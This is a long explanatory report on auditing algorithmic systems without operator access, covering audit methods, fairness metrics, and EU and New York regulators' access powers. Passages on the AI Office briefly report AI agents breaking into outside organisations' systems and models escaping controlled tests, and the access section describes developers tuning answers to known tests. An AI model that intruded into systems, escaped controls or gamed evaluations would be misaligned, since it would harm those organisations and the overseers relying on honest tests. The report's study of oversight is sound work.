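# Adversarial audits of algorithmic systems when regulators and affected communities lack access

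## Two kinds of audit and the access each needs

In an algorithmic audit, investigators examine an automated system, such as one that scores job applicants or prisoners, to find out whether it works as its owners claim and whether it treats anyone unfairly. Some audits have the cooperation of the operator, the organisation that builds or runs the system, which gives auditors access to its data, documents and staff. In adversarial audits, auditors work without that help, using what they can observe or collect from outside. Gemma Galdon Clavell's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2023) says that auditors can use an adversarial audit to complement a full cooperative one, or on its own where regulators or the people affected cannot get access to the system.

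Galdon Clavell wrote the checklist for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and submitted it in January 2023. The EDPB published it on 27 June 2024. According to the EDPB's project page, *AI Auditing*, the Spanish authority proposed the work, an outside contractor produced it, and its views are not necessarily the Board's official position. The sentence is therefore the opinion of one experienced auditor, who directs Eticas, an organisation that conducts both kinds of audit.

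### The end-to-end audit, step by step

Galdon Clavell calls the full cooperative version an end-to-end socio-technical algorithmic audit (E2EST/AA), or end-to-end audit for short. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* covered a conference where she described it as an inquiry that runs from the choice of training data to the moment a person handles the algorithm's decision. In practice, it is a long exchange between the auditors and the development team. Most of the effort goes into what happens before and after the model runs, because a model that performs well in the laboratory can still do harm in use.

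The exchange begins with a model card, a form that records the system's version and owner, its purpose, where its training data came from, which variables drive the decision, how results differ between protected groups, and how someone can contest a decision. The auditors also log which supporting documents exist, including data protection assessments, data-sharing agreements, ethics approvals, academic papers and public code repositories, and record a justification for each one that is missing. An outsider can find the papers and repositories, but nearly everything else on the card is in the operator's files.

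Next the auditors draw a system map, which shows how the model fits into the wider technology and how that technology fits into a working process, up to the decision and how people use it. They can draft the map from the model card, but the developers have to complete and validate it. The questions at this stage include whether the operator has set thresholds for interpreting the results and what it requires of the staff who read them. If nobody can access the code, the auditor should ask whether reverse engineering, or a method such as a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic way to prove a fact without revealing the information behind it), has replaced inspection, so a cooperative audit can also involve outside techniques.

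The third step is a search for bias throughout the system's life, which Galdon Clavell divides into eight "moments". The world becomes data, the data stand for a population, the population yields a sample, and the sample becomes variables and values. The model then extracts patterns from these, the patterns give predictions, the predictions feed decisions, and the decisions act on the world. Bias can enter at any moment, from sources such as selection bias in the data or automation bias, the tendency of staff to defer to the machine. Outsiders mostly see the last moments, so they may establish that decisions treat one group worse without being able to tell at which earlier moment the disparity arose.

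The checklist's minimum programme for bias testing is to define the protected groups, compare the system's outputs with a benchmark or with what really happened, examine the training data, and calculate fairness metrics, starting with the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates. The auditor needs the operator to provide the training data, but may be able to calculate the metrics without the operator's help if it can get enough outputs another way.

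However, a ratio can mislead by itself. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders give an example in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, their paper on measuring fairness. An employer hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates. Both rates are 50%, so the employer passes a test that compares only rates, but the test doesn't show why so few of the candidates are women. They propose comparing three sets of data: the training data, the "operational" data from live use, and reference data on the make-up of the population. The first two have to come from the system's owner, but outsiders can get the reference data from a statistical office.

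An adversarial audit is the optional last test, done once the system is running. Galdon Clavell strongly recommends it for high-risk systems and for unsupervised ones, which find patterns in data without labelled examples. She argues that some omitted variables and proxies only become visible in real use, and that an outside check can verify whether the operator gave the auditors complete and accurate information. At the conference she also suggested that adversarial work could expose audits that were done only as a formality.

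The audit produces three kinds of report. An internal report records the process, the problems and the fixes, and may stay private. A public report describes the system, the method and the improvements, and must include a proposed schedule and metrics for follow-up. Periodic reports show whether the developers have kept testing. Unlike financial auditors, algorithmic auditors are supposed to propose solutions and monitor them, which is hard when the operator will not talk to them.

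The method has a limit even when the operator cooperates fully. Galdon Clavell concedes that it starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to ask whether that system should exist.

### What makes an audit adversarial

Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* defines an adversarial audit as one in which an independent outside party or community examines a system's impact and, as far as possible, its functioning. Unlike other auditors, adversarial auditors cannot access the algorithm or the databases its developers used to design, train and test it, so they collect evidence by other means, such as scraping websites, interviewing the people affected or creating fake accounts.

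Without the operator's help, an auditor has nothing to examine before launch, because the system has no public outputs to record and has not been used on anyone who could describe the result. These audits therefore find problems late. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that outside audits tend to happen after a system has harmed its users, and recommends audits by the operator's own staff before launch partly for that reason. However, an auditor who starts from effects sees the system as people meet it, including whatever staff do with its scores. Shea Brown, head of the auditing company BABL AI, told the same conference that most of the risk his firm finds lies where the algorithm interacts with a person.

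For Eticas Foundation, the aim of such an audit is to identify instances of bias or inefficiency, push developers to deal with them, and help regulators and the public ask the right questions. The foundation does not promise a comprehensive or conclusive assessment of a whole system.

### The trouble with "internal" and "third-party"

Works on auditing use the same terms to mean different things. Eticas calls the cooperative kind of audit "internal" or "second-party", even though independent auditors do the work. Raji, Smart and colleagues use "internal" for an audit by the organisation's own employees, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) likewise reserves the word for an organisation's own audit team. Draft guidance from ISO (2025), the international standards body, uses "second-party" for an organisation's audit of its outside suppliers. Raji, Smart and colleagues also call their framework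 "end-to-end", a term that Marsh, in *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, extends to the entire supply chain, including the workers in Kenya who label violent content and the energy and water that training consumes.

The meaning of "third-party" also varies. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, apply it to anyone without a contract with the developer, from regulators to journalists to affected communities. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use it for independent parties engaged to do an audit, and note that work by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes a similar position and makes formal access a condition of the audits it proposes.

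These labels have some commercial value. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) describes how pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, marketed a peer-reviewed study of its product as a "third-party audit". Researchers objected in an open letter that the company had paid for the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

Some of the confusion arises because the labels mix whom the auditors answer to, which affects their independence, with what the operator lets them see, which affects their evidence. For access, the useful distinction is between cooperative audits, which use data or access that the operator supplies willingly or because the law requires it, and adversarial audits, which are done without it. The end-to-end audit is the most complete form of cooperative audit. A regulator can conduct either kind, depending on whether it can get the data.

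### Four levels of access

What auditors can find out depends on what they can reach. Most audits have one or more of the following:

- Public outputs only. The auditors see the results that the system displays, or that the people it treats can report, and do not choose the inputs. For a prison risk score this is often all there is, since no outsider can feed the tool a case.
- Black-box access. The auditors can send inputs of their own and see what comes back, but nothing of what happens in between.
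- Operator data and documents. This covers training data, records of past decisions, internal test results and written methods.
- White-box access. The auditors can inspect the model itself, including its code and weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Partial views, such as the raw scores behind a yes-or-no answer, go by the name of grey-box access.

The list is not a strict ranking, because its last two levels, the model's weights and the documents and data, each permit tests that the other does not. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) show this in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, where they call the second kind "outside-the-box" access and include source code in it. An auditor with only the weights can search for hidden failures but cannot check whether the training data represented the population, while an auditor with only the data can check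 this but cannot query the model.

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access because nobody can try every input, the auditor's choice of inputs affects the result, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to it without fixing the fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum auditors should have. These positions are compatible, and many adversarial audits have less access than either calls for.

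How much an auditor loses without access seems to depend on what the audit is measuring. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained other networks to act as auditors and estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. When the auditing network was reasonably large, more queries (the range was 4 to 100) cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap can be calculated from the classifier's outputs alone.

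Their second experiment, in which a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, had the opposite result. Auditing networks given only the predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they had, and improved only with access to raw scores and inner layers. The classifiers were toy models with five input variables, so the figures will not carry over to real systems. Still, the pattern is encouraging for outsiders who want to measure a disparity and can gather many observations, but discouraging for anyone who must tell from the outputs alone whether the operator has doctored them.

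Developers of the most advanced AI models often give outside evaluators black-box access before release, on terms the developers set, so black-box access does not by itself make an audit adversarial. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and from time, and mentions that two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lowest of the four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) assumes a few weeks, several versions of the model and some non-public information, so an adversarial audit would not reach even that level.

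### The basic error measures

Arguments about risk tools usually depend on a few measures, and the same tool can look good on one and bad on another. In an invented example, a tool scores 100 people before their release from prison, and 20 of them later reoffend.

| Score | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 16 |
| Medium | 5 | 24 |
| Low | 3 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Suppose the cut-off, the score above which the system labels a case high risk, lies between medium and high. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who got the high-risk label, here 16 of 80, or 20%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome who did not get that label, here 8 of 20, or 40%.

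The tool labelled 76 of the 100 people correctly, fewer than the 80 it would have got right by calling nobody high risk. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct labels in each column. It is 70% for this tool (the average of 60% and 80%) and 50%, the level of chance, for a tool that flags nobody.

If the operator lowers the cut-off so that medium scores also count as high risk, the false positive rate rises to 50% and the false negative rate falls to 15%, even though the model and the people are the same. Two auditors who assume different cut-offs will therefore report different error rates, which can both be correct for the cut-offs they used.

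The AUC (area under the curve) avoids the problem by ignoring the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and the reoffender has the higher score in the equivalent of 1,184 of them, so the AUC is 0.74. Chance would give 0.5. But the AUC does not show how many people the operator wrongly flags in practice.

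To test for bias, auditors fill in the same table for each group. The news organisation ProPublica did this for a recidivism score sold by Northpointe and found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white ones, a difference in false positive rate (FPR). *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites this analysis as a model of outside auditing.

Such a comparison requires each person's score, group and later outcome, which operators do not always have. Galdon Clavell and colleagues assume that data from live use contain the system's predictions but not the true outcomes, and only rarely the sensitive attributes. The training data contain all three, but they describe the people whose records were used to build the model, who may differ from the people it scores today.

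## What regulators can obtain

Between them, regulators have the legal power to obtain much of what outside auditors lack, such as training data, records of past decisions and source code. When a regulator uses this material, the audit is cooperative even if the operator did not want to hand it over. In the EU, several laws divide these powers among different kinds of authority, and there is hardly any record of the newest powers being used.

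### Data protection authorities

The oldest of these powers belong to the national data protection authorities, which enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 58 lets the authorities order an organisation that controls personal data, or a company that processes data on its behalf, to provide any information the authorities need. They can also conduct data protection audits, obtain all the personal data necessary for their work and, subject to procedural law, enter premises and examine equipment. They can act on a complaint or on their own initiative, and don't need to suspect a breach. If they find a breach, they can order changes, ban the processing or impose a fine.

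For a system that scores people, this power covers most of what an auditor would want, including the inputs, the scores and whatever the operator recorded about each person afterwards. It is less clear whether the power extends to the model itself. Article 58 does not mention source code or weights, so an authority has to argue that they are information it needs. The power may also not apply to a software vendor that never handles personal data.

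The GDPR also does not apply when police or prison services process personal data to prevent crime or carry out sentences. A separate directive covers that work and requires each country to give its data protection authority effective investigative powers, including access to the personal data and other information it needs. The details depend on national law.

Authorities have used these powers to investigate algorithmic systems. In 2021, Italy's authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million after inspecting how its platform rated riders and assigned their work. The same year, the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using people's nationality, including as an input to a system that flagged childcare benefit applications as risky.

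### Market surveillance authorities

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, relies on national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many tools used in hiring, lending and policing. *Article 74*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of these systems, the companies that develop them or market them under their own name, to give the authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets. The authorities do not need to suspect a breach, but they can only ask for what is relevant and necessary to their tasks.

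Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the high-risk requirements. It must also have either exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. Article 74 does not mention model weights, and it isn't obvious that "source code" includes them.

Under the AI Act, the authority responsible for a system depends on how the system is used. Financial supervisors oversee the systems that banks use in financial services. For law enforcement, migration and justice, each country must appoint its data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. A prison risk tool would probably come under this rule, so one authority could hold both privacy powers and AI Act powers over it.

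The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, did not change Article 74 but postponed the duties that the article helps to enforce. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties would have started. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

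The delay covers both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the duty to draw up technical documentation. So until December 2027 the authorities probably have very little to demand under Article 74, and they have had no breaches of the high-risk duties to pursue.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A prison service that keeps using the same tool could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for almost four more years.

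### Fundamental rights bodies

Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, a separate power to obtain documentation. The Omnibus changed how they obtain it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Under the old text, a rights body could request any documentation that the Act required for the high-risk uses listed in one of its annexes, and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it asks that authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, get the material from the provider or the deployer (the organisation that uses the system).

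The new version is wider in some respects. It covers "information" as well as documentation, requires a machine-readable format and no longer mentions the annex. A rights body keeps any power it has under other laws to question an operator directly, but under the AI Act it now depends on another authority to pass on its requests.

The rights body already depended on the market surveillance authority for testing. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, the rights body can make a reasoned request for a technical test of the system if the documents are insufficient to establish whether someone has broken fundamental rights law. The authority must organise the test "within a reasonable time" and involve the body closely. The article sets no deadline in days and does not let the rights body run the test itself if the authority is slow. An equality body that suspects a hiring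 tool of discrimination might get evidence sooner by testing it from outside.

### The Commission's powers over AI companies

The European Commission has exclusive powers over general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and exercises them through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and information from the provider. If these are insufficient to assess compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

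The procedural rules go much further than Article 74. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Casper and colleagues described how a developer who knows a black-box test can adjust the system's answers to it, and this power addresses that weakness.

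These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received requests about safety, security and copyright.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, the AI Office wrote to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. These are all requests for information, which give regulators far less access than inspecting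 model weights would.

The Commission has been firmer in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. But *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far these powers extend, now that models have repeatedly escaped from controlled tests.

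The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising two groups of AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. The first group is systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

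The office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and some additional ones. Its staff can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and seal rooms. It can order an operator to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. An operator may decline to answer a simple request for information, but can be fined for a false or misleading answer. The office can also require an answer by formal decision and enforce it with daily penalties.

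If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it can apply to the AI Office. The office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant.

### Online platforms and the yearly audit

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has a more established system of compulsory access. Its strictest rules apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission supervises them with each country's national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator.

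Under Article 40, the Commission and the coordinator in the platform's home country can demand the data they need to monitor compliance. They can also ask a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including the recommender systems that choose what users see. They don't have to allege a breach to do either. (The same article gives some researchers a way to obtain data.) The Commission can also inspect premises, order access to databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts to help.

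The Commission has used several of these powers on the social network X. It opened formal proceedings in December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about the recommender system and recent changes to it, ordered X to preserve documents about future changes, and asked for access to some of X's commercial data interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The decision left the questions about the recommender system unresolved.

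Article 37 requires each very large platform or search engine to pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with the DSA every year, including its duties to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service. In this compulsory form of cooperative audit, the operator must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, answer their questions, and refrain from influencing or obstructing them.

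Several rules protect the auditors' independence. They cannot have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out their recommendations or why it won't. The platform later publishes the audit report, but can remove confidential information. The first reports came out in late 2024.

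The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, though, and the auditor assesses whether the platform has met its legal duties. An end-to-end audit instead covers how a system treats people, from the training data to the final effect. The platform's auditor could conclude that its risk assessment was adequate without measuring any disparity between groups of users.

The Omnibus may give these audits more weight. Its preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are part of a very large platform, although the AI Office can still investigate. The AI Office's first evidence about such a system could therefore come from an auditor that the operator selected.

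### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on publication instead of inspection. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* explains that employers cannot use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. The department has enforced the law since July 2023. The audit must be independent, and the employer must post the results, including statistics on how people of different sexes and racial groups fare under the tool. Outsiders can read the results without asking for access, but the system depends on employers admitting that they use a tool the law covers.

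Few employers seem to publish the audits of hiring tools that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tool, and an outsider cannot tell an employer with no such tool from one that is hiding it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found only 116 public audits from July 2023 to early November 2024, and had great difficulty finding them and extracting their contents.

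The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, then audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance and problems in how the department handled complaints.

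RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. The department promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations.

The 17 are only potential violations, and the review was too small to give a citywide rate. Still, a second group of officials applying the same law found far more to question. Regulators most need to find the employers that do not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, but the department had particular trouble in those cases, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

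### Legal power and working capacity

New York had a law in force and an agency to apply it, but the agency found little. The EU authorities have much stronger powers, but it is doubtful that they can use them widely in the next few years.

Staffing is the most obvious constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for the new powers over general-purpose models had 36 people. That may be enough to read documents from 30 companies, but evaluating many models with employee-level access would be a much larger job. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office without giving a number, and leaves funding to the normal budget procedure.

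Outside experts can add technical skill, and the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it could exclude some of the people who know these models best.

National authorities are further behind. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight of the 27 member states had named a single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The Omnibus gives the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The delay in setting up these authorities also weakens Article 77, since a rights body cannot get documents or a test through an authority that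 is not yet working.

Regulators can take a long time to use even well-established powers. The Commission took two years to reach its first decision against X. Under the GDPR, a cross-border case usually goes to the authority where the company has its main EU base, and other authorities may wait years for the result. From 2027, a regulation the EU adopted in November 2025 will normally limit such investigations to 15 months, with a possible 12-month extension for complex ones.

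Regulators can also spend a lot of time defending their procedures in court. In September 2025, in cases brought by Meta and TikTok, the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the fees the two companies pay towards DSA supervision, because the Commission had used the wrong legal form to set out how it calculated them. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error, so the ruling did not stop supervision.

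### Why a regulator may start from outside

Even a regulator that can demand any information needs to know where to look. New York's department struggled to identify employers that had disclosed nothing. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another company's platform. Outside tests and complaints can reveal problems that no operator has reported. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page describes complaints from individuals as essential to enforcement.

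Outside evidence can also help a regulator meet the legal conditions for internal access. The AI Office needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it opens an investigation into an AI system. A national authority that wants the office to act has to describe the facts and give well-founded reasons, and may wait up to four months for a decision. If an inspection requires a court's permission, the judge can ask why the office suspects an infringement.

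A disparity measured from public outputs would be useful in all these cases and help the regulator decide which records to request. Under Article 74, the authority has to try tests based on the provider's own material before it can obtain source code, so a measured disparity would not be enough by itself. But it could help show that this material is insufficient.

Another advantage is that the operator gets no warning. The AI Office must notify the operator when it opens an investigation, and a request for information has to state its purpose. An operator warned in this way can change the system before anyone records how it behaved. EU product law lets market surveillance authorities obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them, and Article 74 allows them to do this remotely. An official could presumably open an ordinary customer account, save the system's answers, and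 later compare them with what the provider supplies. This works only for systems that the public can use, so it would not help with a prison risk tool.

Regulators can also combine the two approaches. In January 2025, the Commission demanded internal documents from X and also asked for access to its commercial interfaces, which would let the Commission observe directly how the platform moderated content and how widely posts from particular accounts spread. It could then check the company's explanations against what it saw.

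Regulators face limits on how they can use and share the evidence they compel. The AI Office can use what it collects through its powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. Under the Omnibus's preamble, officials can use information obtained under the AI Act in a DSA case, or information obtained under the DSA in an AI Act case, only if the company agrees. National authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so the people a system scores may never see it. These limits don't apply to observations of public outputs, although privacy law still covers any personal data in them.

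## What affected people and researchers can obtain

People outside the operator and the state have no general right to inspect a system, but they have narrower rights. Individuals can ask for the records an organisation holds on them, anyone can request documents from a public body, and researchers can seek data from the largest online platforms. Some people have used these rights to measure things an operator did not publish, though it has often taken years and sometimes a lawsuit.

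### Records about oneself

Article 15 of the GDPR lets anyone ask an organisation whether it holds personal data on them and obtain a copy. The request is normally free, and the organisation has a month to answer, or three for complex requests. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people don't have to give a reason for asking. The copy should include data the organisation generated itself, such as a credit profile, so people can often see both their score and the information behind it.

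If a decision is fully automated and has serious consequences, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached this rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. According to the Viennese court that later heard her case, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

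An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision rejected an application from the woman who had brought the case. She sued again, and the Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information it gave her.

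An auditor with all this could have recalculated her score and compared it with other people's. The Court of Justice did not endorse the list. It held that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

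The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. Austrian law had generally allowed companies to refuse access that would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if an answer would reveal other people's data.

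A single explanation can show an auditor a wrong input or an absurd rule, but not whether the company treats one group worse than another. Many explanations would be more useful, because the auditor could check whether they are consistent with each other and with the scores.

The right is also weaker where staff make the final decision. The court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, but a prison service could argue that its staff use the tool only as advice. Prisons also come under the separate directive on criminal justice data. The directive's right of access does not mention the logic of automated decisions, and countries can restrict access for reasons such as public security.

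Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone the decision seriously affects can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But until the postponed high-risk rules begin in December 2027, an organisation can probably argue that it has no high-risk system to explain.

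The AI Act also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority. But the authority does not have to deal with the complaint, according to an analysis that the Center for Democracy and Technology presented at a meeting of campaign groups. The European AI & Society Fund's *How the AI accountability Community of Practice helps collectively shape the direction* reports that the analysis recommended using the GDPR where possible because it offers more remedies, including compensation.

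### Pooling requests: the Uber audit

Individual records become much more informative when many people combine them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used data from the access requests of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, where a version of the GDPR still applies. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber supplied them to the drivers' representative but had no part in the audit, which the researchers call "non-consensual". They believe it is the first large audit of this kind.

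The drivers wanted to know what happened after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. Before then, Uber charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed 25% of the fare. Afterwards, the passenger's price and the driver's pay varied independently. Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and banned drivers from asking them, but the figure was still in the files Uber had to disclose.

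The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that drivers had authorised to request their data from Uber. A typical response contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The files did not identify individual trips, so the researchers matched fares to payments by timestamp. They discussed early charts with 15 drivers, who helped choose what to measure, including time spent waiting for jobs.

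Uber's average cut was still 25% after the change, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. The average stayed the same partly because on other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber generally took a larger share of expensive fares.

Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and including waiting time, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. If waiting time is left out, as Uber prefers, hourly pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, so most of the loss seems to have come from longer waits. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

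Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some of the claims were "totally false". The company also said that its average weekly share had been stable for several years, according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, which is compatible with the study's finding of a stable average. The disagreement is partly about whether the average or the median matters more, and drivers who rarely get the trips on which Uber loses money have good reason to care about the median.

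Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their 258 volunteers are a small part of a workforce of about 100,000, and that people who sign up for such a scheme may already have had problems with Uber. They also cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from that of other changes at the time, such as in passenger demand or the number of drivers. The BBC says Worker Info Exchange, which campaigns for drivers, commissioned the study. But the paper describes a partnership, names an Oxford research programme as its funder and declares no competing interests. The researchers published their code and data, so others can check the calculations.

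The operator also controls what the files contain. In February 2022 the field that recorded the passenger's fare apparently changed meaning, and it changed back about a year later. The researchers noticed because they had checked the figures with drivers, but they still had to leave that year out of their analysis of Uber's cut.

This method also depends on the right to request records for any reason. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests from people who abuse that right for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts read "abuse", an EU company could use such a rule to refuse requests from drivers who want to investigate their pay. The rule would not apply in the UK.

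### Source code as a public record

When a public body runs the system, freedom of information law may give outsiders documents that individuals could not otherwise get. An important recent case concerns BOSCO, a program that Spain's government uses to decide who gets a discount on their electricity bill. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag without reasons, which the company must follow.

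Rejected applicants contacted Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the free-software campaign group FSFE, describes a retired widow whose pension status entitled her to the discount whatever her income. BOSCO rejected her because she had applied on the basis of income. FSFE also reports that about 1.5 million people got the discount after the government introduced BOSCO, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme. The drop doesn't show how often the program was wrong, because the rules had changed and everyone had to apply again.

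Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specifications, test results and source code in 2018. The ministry did not respond, according to *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*, a summary by Spain's freedom of information authority, the Council of Transparency and Good Governance. The council ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered protected by copyright. Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, includes a functional analysis of BOSCO and a set of use cases that the ministry handed over. By 2019 Civio had found significant errors without seeing any code, but it couldn't tell whether there were more.

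Two courts then refused to order the code's release. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) says the second court relied on a government report claiming that outsiders could use the code to attack official systems, mine cryptocurrency and reach the tax agency's data.

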